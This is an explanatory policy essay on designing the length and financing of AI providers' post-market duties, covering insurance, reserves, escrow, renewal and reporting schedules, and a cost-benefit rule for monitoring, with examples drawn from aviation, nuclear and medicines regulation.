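Insurance is the most direct way to pay injured people, but a policy's terms can exclude some of them. PIP, a company that had filled breast implants with industrial silicone, collapsed in 2010. French law required device makers to have insurance, but PIP's policy covered only harm in France. A German patient challenged this limit, and in 2020 the EU's Court of Justice found that the EU ban on discrimination by nationality did not apply to her case. EU medical device law now requires manufacturers to have enough financial cover for their potential liability, in proportion to the device's risk and the company's size.

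Insurance that covers only claims made while the policy is in force can also leave a gap. If the maker of an X-ray tool closes in 2031 and stops paying premiums, a patient who discovers a missed tumour in 2034 may have no insurer to claim against. Law firms in England and Wales must therefore have six years of cover after they close. A similar rule for diagnostic AI would need a longer period, since the Product Liability Directive allows claims for at least ten years after release.

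Insurers may also refuse to cover AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses to exclude generative AI from general business policies. If lawmakers required insurance before insurers were willing to sell it, insurers would in effect decide which companies could release a product.

Setting money aside works for duties whose cost is fairly predictable. The X-ray company that sold its last copy in December 2031 owed seven more years of surveillance. At €200,000 a year and 3% interest, it would need about €1.25 million on the day of the last sale, or €2,500 from each of 500 hospitals. A separate trust would have to hold the money, or the company's creditors could take it. American landfill operators normally have to guarantee the cost of 30 years of care after a site closes. The amount can become too low if regulators do not update it. The minimum bond for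 cleaning up an oil lease on US federal land stayed at $10,000 from 1960 until 2024, and taxpayers have paid to plug many abandoned wells.

Business customers have long used escrow, in which they pay a third party to hold a supplier's source code and release it if the supplier fails. For an AI system, the deposit would have to include the weights, filters, instructions and tests, and the provider would need to renew it with every update. Escrow would have helped Moxie's owners more than Second Sight's patients, who needed spare parts as well as software. Most hospitals could not retrain an X-ray model even if they had all its files, so escrow works better when it comes with money to hire someone who can. The recitals to the Cyber Resilience Act encourage manufacturers to consider releasing their source code when support ends, to the public or to a company that will continue the repairs.

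Naming a successor in advance avoids a rushed search for a buyer. When high gas prices drove many British energy suppliers out of business in 2021, the regulator moved more than two million customers to other suppliers, and households later shared the cost through their bills. Those customers still got the same gas, but a hospital that changed suppliers for its X-ray tool would get a different tool. The successor would therefore need the old tool's weights and the right to run them, at least until hospitals had tested a replacement. It would also need a reason to accept, since few companies would volunteer to take over a chatbot along with the lawsuits against it. Bankruptcy courts let buyers leave the lawsuits behind for this reason.

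Compensation funds can pay injured people even when nobody can identify a solvent company at fault. The American vaccine programme, which began paying claims in 1988, is funded by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. The EU Product Liability Directive allows, but does not require, member states to use or create such schemes for people who cannot claim because the liable company is insolvent or no longer exists. A levy on AI could also be charged per use. For example, a charge of €0.10 for each X-ray analysed would raise €1 million from ten million images. Careful companies would pay for harm caused by careless ones, unless the fund charged more to companies with worse records.

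### Do these requirements favour large companies?

Small companies would find insurance and reserves harder to afford. A fixed premium of €50,000 is 5% of revenue for a company that earns €1 million, but 0.005% for one that earns €1 billion. The largest providers could cover their own losses without an insurer. Fewer small companies would mean less competition, and perhaps fewer tools for rare diseases or poor countries.

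Insurance is also harder to arrange for openly released models. A university that gives a model away earns no money from it to pay a premium, and insurers cannot easily price the risk from unknown users who may alter it. If the university kept the model private to avoid the cost, researchers could not inspect it. Users would also lose a protection against company failure, because anyone who has the weights can keep running the model after its maker closes. Moxie's owners, for example, would have been much better off with a model that ran inside the robot.

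If the provider avoids the cost, though, patients and families bear it instead. Small companies are often the most likely to fail, so exempting all of them would remove the protection where people most need it. A fairer approach is to base each company's payment on the risk and scale of use, as EU device law does for financial cover, and to let small companies join a shared insurance pool. A start-up that sells X-ray software to five hospitals would still pay, but far less than one that sells to 500.

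For open-weight models, lawmakers could place the financial duties on companies that sell products or services built on the model. Those companies have revenue, know what the product does, and can keep logs. The original developer would keep the inexpensive duties to warn, correct and report. This answers most of the objection for ordinary models. It does not work for a model that could help someone cause a disaster, because the person misusing it will not buy insurance and no reserve would be large enough. Discouraging open release of such a model to some extent may be justified, and it would be better to do so openly, by requiring testing before release, than through an insurance premium that only large companies can pay.

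## How should the length of each duty be set?

No single rule suits all of an AI company's duties. How long a company monitors a system should depend on how much people use it, security support needs an end date that buyers can plan around, and companies should keep records until the deadline for claims has passed. Regulators of cars, aircraft, nuclear plants and medicines have set the length of safety duties in different ways, and researchers have proposed several of these approaches for AI.

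### Fixed terms

American car makers must repair safety defects free of charge for 15 years after a car is first sold. The owner, the maker and the insurer can work out the end date from the sales record. The maker cannot shorten the term by withdrawing the model. Nor can it do so by predicting a short life for the car, as medical device companies in Britain can for their devices.

A known end date also makes the duty easier to pay for. Suppose a company sells 10,000 dictation recorders and has to supply security fixes for five years, at $100,000 a year. It can cover the $500,000 total by adding $50 to the price of each recorder. If it had to supply fixes for as long as anyone used a recorder, the total might be $500,000 or $2 million, and an insurer would charge extra for the uncertainty.

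Lawmakers have to set a fixed term before they know how long people will use the product. Many hosted models stay available for only 12 to 18 months, while people still download BERT, a model from 2018. A fixed term therefore works best as a minimum, like the five-year term in the Cyber Resilience Act.

### As long as anyone uses the product

Under a system known as continuing airworthiness, aircraft makers must deal with safety problems in their designs for as long as the planes are in service. The maker collects reports of faults, investigates them and designs a repair. The regulator can then issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or repair every plane of that type, and an owner who misses the deadline may not fly the plane. American makers must report certain dangerous faults even in planes too old for most lawsuits under the 18-year limit.

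The case for this design is that passengers on a 40-year-old plane need protection from design faults as much as passengers on a new one. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites continuing airworthiness as a precedent for independent oversight of the most advanced AI models throughout their working lives. It argues that outsiders should check the models because companies under commercial pressure are poor judges of their own products. It also compares AI's effects on children's development to the long-term side effects of medicines, which pre-approval trials can miss.

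A 2021 healthcare proposal, *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI*, sets no end point for monitoring because data, patients and medical practice keep changing. It recommends that hospitals have a plan for safely removing an AI system if it starts to fail or its maker goes out of business.

Governments keep registers of aircraft, so a regulator can find every owner. Most AI products have no such register, and a company that sells a downloaded program may not know which copies are still running. British hospitals must keep lists of their imaging software, and these could serve as a register if hospitals shared them with the regulator.

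### Approval that lapses unless renewed

European Union law requires nuclear operators to reassess the safety of each plant at least every ten years. The operator compares the plant with current standards, checks how its parts have aged, and makes any improvements that are reasonably practicable. The regulator can order changes or a shutdown, but the review does not usually set an end date for the plant's licence. American licences, by contrast, expire after an initial term of up to 40 years, and each renewal adds up to 20.

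An expiry date requires the operator to show that the plant is still safe. Without one, a regulator needs signs of danger before it can act. Expiry dates are therefore valuable for catching faults that nobody reports, such as drift, and small changes that add up, such as the 35 minor updates to the gas program.

Researchers have drawn on nuclear regulation for AI, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). Wasil, for example, recommends "affirmative safety", under which developers must show that certain risks stay below set limits. Developers would have to show this again at renewal.

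Several recent proposals would put an end date on permission to use an AI system:

- *R-BED* (2026) would have each authorisation record who gave it, when it expires, what would end it sooner, and how the organisation will detect those conditions. Renewal would count as a new authorisation.
- *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes certificates that cover a specific use for a limited time. A system that drifted out of compliance would automatically lose its permission to operate.
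- Liu and Liu (2026), in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, argue that hospitals should be able to renew, restrict, suspend or withdraw permission for a clinical AI system when the original conditions no longer hold.
- *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that an auditor's assurance should either expire or drop to a lower level when its assumptions fail, with more frequent audits for systems that change quickly.

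Evidence from repeated fairness audits suggests that the ten-year interval used for nuclear plants would be far too long for approvals of language models. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes audits of hosted models from five providers over thirteen months, in which the models judged business pitches. All sixteen runs showed a preference for an elite education, but one model's pattern of effects changed within a year while its name stayed the same, so the first audit no longer described it. A change in one model is not enough to establish the right interval for all of them.

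Medicines provide the best argument against routine renewal. Under the EU's new pharmaceutical law, an authorisation will normally last indefinitely. EMA, the EU's medicines agency, says this avoids unnecessary paperwork and that its scientific committees can still require a renewal on safety grounds. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving advanced AI models, also rejects regular renewal because the technology moves quickly. It would instead require capability tests and incident reports for as long as a model is deployed. This approach suits a hosted model that its provider will retire within 18 months better than an X-ray tool that a hospital may run for ten years.

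A lapse can also do harm. If an X-ray tool lost its approval overnight because a company had filed a form late, hospitals would have to stop using it even if it was safe. A regulator could first stop the company from taking new customers, then give existing ones a few months to replace the tool. It should reserve immediate shutdown for serious danger.

### Reports that become less frequent

European drug companies send regulators periodic reports that weigh a medicine's benefits against its risks, less often as the medicine gets older. The current intervals come from the EU's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), as later amended. The new intervals below come from the final compromise text of its replacement, published by the Council of the EU (2026).

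| Time since the medicine went on sale | Current interval | New interval |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 and 2 | Six months | One year |
| Years 3 and 4 | One year | One year |
| Year 5 | Three years | One year |
| Years 6 to 11 | Three years | Three years |
| Year 12 onwards | Three years | Five years |

A company would write ten reports in the first 16 years under the current schedule and eight under the new one. The new directive enters into force on 23 December 2026 (RAPS, *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month*, 2026). Most of its provisions will apply from December 2028 (EPTRI, *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted*, 2026).

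This design concentrates effort in the period when new faults are most likely. It would suit Lee and colleagues' data, in which first recalls of AI devices became less frequent as the devices aged.

The intervals are only a default. EMA's *Periodic safety update reports (PSURs)* describes a binding list that can set a different interval for each active substance. The agency updates the list every month and can respond to new safety information, although changes normally take effect after six months. Authorities can also demand a report at any time, so a regulator that learns of a new risk in a medicine's tenth year does not have to wait for the next scheduled one.

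AI systems fit the default schedule less well because they and their surroundings change. A pill contains the same substance in its twelfth year as in its first, but an X-ray tool may be running a new model by then or reading images from new scanners. Suppose a tool goes on sale in January 2028 and follows the current drug schedule. Its maker would report in January 2032 and next in January 2035. If hospitals changed their scanners in February 2032, a resulting fall in accuracy might not appear in a report for almost three years.

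The schedule could restart after a major update, which would bring back six-monthly reports when they are most useful. Drift would not trigger a restart, because it happens without an update. Hospitals would still need a simple regular check between full reports, such as a count of missing inputs.

### Duties revived by events

Aviation regulators also use events to decide when a company must repeat its checks. DO-330, a standard for the software tools used to build and test aircraft systems, specifies which changes require a tool to be qualified again. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) proposes something similar for AI. Each document used to support claims about a system would list the events that end the document's validity, set a maximum time before the next review, and name the person who must start that review. For an AI system that answers questions from a database,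 one such event could be a large enough change to the database.

The paper claims that no current AI governance instrument does all this. The EU's Code of Practice comes fairly close, with risk reports updated every six months and in response to events.

This design is attractive mainly because it avoids the cost of rechecking systems that have given no cause for concern. The Paragon Institute (2025), an American think tank, wants regulators to monitor only those AI medical devices whose consistency is objectively in doubt. It notes that the FDA has acknowledged lacking the resources to order much more surveillance.

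However, objective doubt about a device can arise only after somebody notices a problem, and changes to hosted models are easy to miss. *Auditing a Moving Target* found that no provider's contract guaranteed a stable model or advance notice of changes. Providers that disclosed changes did so on their websites, not in the model's answers, so an auditor who only tested the model could miss them. A duty triggered only by events could therefore leave a slowly failing system unchecked for years.

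A technical fix is possible for hosted models. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a tamper-evident digital fingerprint that the company would create for its system. If the fingerprint changed, auditors would know to review the system again, without needing to see the model's weights. The fingerprint would not reveal changes in users or patients, so a maximum time between reviews would still be necessary.

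Regulators also have to decide which events are important enough to require a new assessment. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), one practitioner warned against reassessing a system after every minor change, and the paper recommends a new assessment only when a change could materially affect the original conclusion. Liu and Liu's reasons for a review are changes of model, vendor, data source, patient population, purpose, workflow or degree of autonomy, as well as rising complaints and repeated overrides of the system by staff.

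### When is monitoring worth its cost?

A regulator could decide how long monitoring should last by comparing the harm it prevents with what it costs. The simplest version of the rule is to continue as long as:

*N* × *h* × *r* × *L* > yearly cost of monitoring

Here *N* is the number of uses a year, *h* is the rate of serious errors per use, *r* is the share of those errors that monitoring would prevent, and *L* is the average loss per error.

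Suppose a hypothetical X-ray tool is used 200,000 times a year and makes one serious error in every 50,000 uses, or four a year. If monitoring would prevent a quarter of those errors and each error costs $100,000, monitoring saves $100,000 a year. That is more than the $60,000 it costs, so it should continue.

Each use produces an average benefit of 50 cents (1/50,000 × 1/4 × $100,000), so the break-even point is 120,000 uses a year. If drift doubles the error rate, the average benefit rises to $1 per use and the break-even point falls to 60,000 uses a year.

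Suppose use of the tool falls by a fifth every year as hospitals replace it. Hospitals would use it 128,000 times in the third year and 102,400 times in the fourth, so monitoring would end after three years. With the doubled error rate, monitoring would continue for six years.

The company could also do some monitoring short of the full program. Suppose a yearly test cost $10,000 and prevented 10% of the errors. The test alone would be worth its cost above 50,000 uses a year. Full monitoring would cost another $50,000 and prevent a further 15% of the errors, which would be worthwhile only above about 167,000 uses a year. As use of the tool declined, the company would carry out full monitoring in the first year and the cheaper test for the next six. It would reduce monitoring because use had fallen, not because the tool had aged.

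### What the cost rule leaves out

The first problem is that nobody knows *h* exactly, and a small chance of a serious hidden fault can matter more than the best estimate. Suppose use has fallen to 100,000 a year. At one error in 50,000 uses, monitoring saves only $50,000 a year and should stop. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the true rate is one in 5,000, because of a fault nobody has found. The probability-weighted average rate is 3.8 errors per 100,000 uses, which makes monitoring worth $95,000 a year, well above its cost.

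Monitoring also takes time to detect a change in the error rate. At 200,000 uses, a doubling would raise the average number of errors from four to eight a year. If the company treated eight or more errors in a year as a sign of doubling, it would have a false alarm in about 5% of normal years and would miss a real doubling about 45% of the time in any given year. Like the rule of three, these figures assume that errors are independent and that somebody reports every one.

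The rule adds up losses regardless of who bears them. In the original example, monitoring costs the company $60,000 and saves patients $100,000 in losses. If the company would have to pay compensation for only a quarter of those losses, monitoring would save it only $25,000, and it would choose to stop monitoring. A regulator should therefore use the full loss to patients, and the company should not make the decision alone. The total can also hide an unfair pattern, such as four errors a year that all affect older women.

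What a company learns from one system can help people who use another. If the same model runs in three other products, finding a fault in the X-ray tool could prevent errors in all four. A monitoring duty whose length is based only on the errors prevented in the X-ray tool would end too early.

The rule can also reward a company for losing control of the copies it has released. If the company could not reach most of them, monitoring might prevent only 5% of errors instead of 25%, and the break-even point would rise from 120,000 uses to 600,000. A company could therefore reduce its obligations by shutting down its update system. To prevent this, a regulator could calculate *r* as if the company had kept a reasonable way to send updates and warnings.

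Some duties should not depend on this calculation. A hiring tool may receive so few applications from disabled people that checking whether it treats them fairly might never be worth the expense, but they still have a right to equal treatment. Liu and Liu similarly argue that majority support in public consultations on clinical AI cannot waive safety obligations or protections against discrimination. The calculation also works poorly for security, because attackers look for the rare input that causes a failure.

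The rule is most useful for deciding how much monitoring to do beyond a legal minimum. A regulator or company has to state its assumptions to use the rule, so a hospital that disagrees with one of the numbers can change it and see whether the answer changes.

### How would companies respond?

If a duty ends when the company withdraws the product, the company has a reason to withdraw it early. Suppose the X-ray tool's last few hospitals bring in $50,000 a year after all expenses except monitoring, which costs $60,000. The company would save $10,000 a year by withdrawing the tool, even if it still helped patients. A company that suspected a fault could also withdraw the tool before investigating, and patients whose tumours it had missed might never be told.

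The new EU medicines directive deals with this problem. EMA currently only encourages companies to keep collecting side-effect reports after they give up a medicine's authorisation. Under the compromise text from the Council of the EU, a company's safety duties will continue for an "appropriate period", which the regulator must approve before the authorisation ends. An AI provider could likewise have to agree on a period of incident reporting and follow-up with hospitals before it retired a tool.

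A duty that never ends may instead discourage companies from releasing useful products. At 5% interest, paying $60,000 a year for monitoring costs about $463,000 in today's money over ten years, and $1.2 million if the payments never end. A company that expected to earn $800,000 from a tool, before paying for monitoring, would release it under the ten-year duty but not under the endless one. The company might instead offer the tool only as a hosted service, so that it could end all use when it chose. That would make monitoring easier, but hospitals would lose the option of running the tool themselves.

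Tying the duty's length to the number of uses avoids both problems, but only if the count is reliable. The provider of a hosted model can count uses from its own records, but it has a reason to underreport them. It could also split one product with 200,000 uses into two with 100,000 each and argue that neither reaches the break-even point of 120,000. Regulators should add up the uses of all versions that share a model and check the figures against billing records.

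When a product is downloaded, the company can't see how much it is used and has to estimate. Drug companies also sell medicines without seeing who takes them. Their safety reports must include sales figures and an estimate of how many people have taken the medicine. An AI company could multiply the number of hospitals that bought its tool by the number of X-rays a typical hospital reads. Customers could also send a yearly total, which need not contain any patient data. If the company had no credible estimate, the duty could run for a fixed term instead.

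Duties that restart after an event can discourage that event. González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024) report in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* that radiology companies rarely updated their models when each update meant paying for a new approval. Patients needed those updates, which can correct for drift. Regulators can reduce this problem by approving planned changes in advance. Planned changes and monitoring together were one of the three main topics of the UK's trial programme for AI devices, according to the UK government's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*.

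A company may also look less hard for faults if finding one brings back expensive duties, so someone else should be able to start a review. Liu and Liu propose giving this power to a named person or body outside the team running the system. In a hospital, that could be a patient safety committee.

Renewals give companies a reason to keep collecting evidence, but there must be enough competent people to judge it. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that rigid standards can turn audits into box-ticking, while loose ones can let companies shop for a lenient auditor. It recommends an independent body to oversee auditors and a training programme to produce more of them. If a regulator introduced yearly renewals before enough auditors existed, it would have to delay decisions or extend approvals automatically, and the expiry date would have little effect.

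### Matching designs to duties

The table below is an original analysis, not a summary of current law or of any single proposal.

| Duty | Design | Hosted | Downloaded | Embedded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Lasts while people use the system, with less effort as use falls and more after changes | Until retirement, based on counted uses | A fixed minimum after the last sale, then while known customers still use it | The hardware's likely working life, based on totals from customers |
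| Reassessment of high-risk systems | Renewal at set intervals, and sooner after major changes | About once a year | Every few years for each version in use | Every few years, and after major changes to the hardware |
| Incident reports | No end date while the company exists | Continue after retirement | Continue after support ends | Continue after support ends |
| Security fixes | A fixed minimum, longer if people are likely to use the product longer | Until retirement | A published date that covers the last buyers | The likely working life of each unit |
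| Records | Until the time for claims runs out | Provider keeps basic logs and a working copy of each version | Deployer keeps basic logs; provider keeps each version | Deployer copies the logs before disposing of the device |
| Notice | A fixed minimum, longer if customers have to test a replacement | Before access ends | Before support ends | Before support ends or an essential server shuts down |
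| Compensation | A fixed cut-off | Counted from retirement | Counted from the end of the provider's control, and no earlier than the end of required support | The same as for downloaded products |

The time limit for compensation could start at release for copies the provider could never update or collect logs from. Companies that build products on free open-weight models should take on most of the monitoring of those models.

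The yearly interval for reassessing hosted systems is provisional and based on how often providers change or replace their models. A regulator could lengthen it for a system that keeps passing. Downloaded software changes less often, but the conditions in which it is used still change, so it also needs reassessment, at longer intervals.

The duty in the records row goes beyond current EU law. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) points out that the AI Act's rules on documents and logs do not require anyone to keep the exact model version in working order. A company could therefore keep ten years of paperwork about a system that no expert can run. Lawmakers would have to require a working copy separately, with an exception for models too dangerous to keep.
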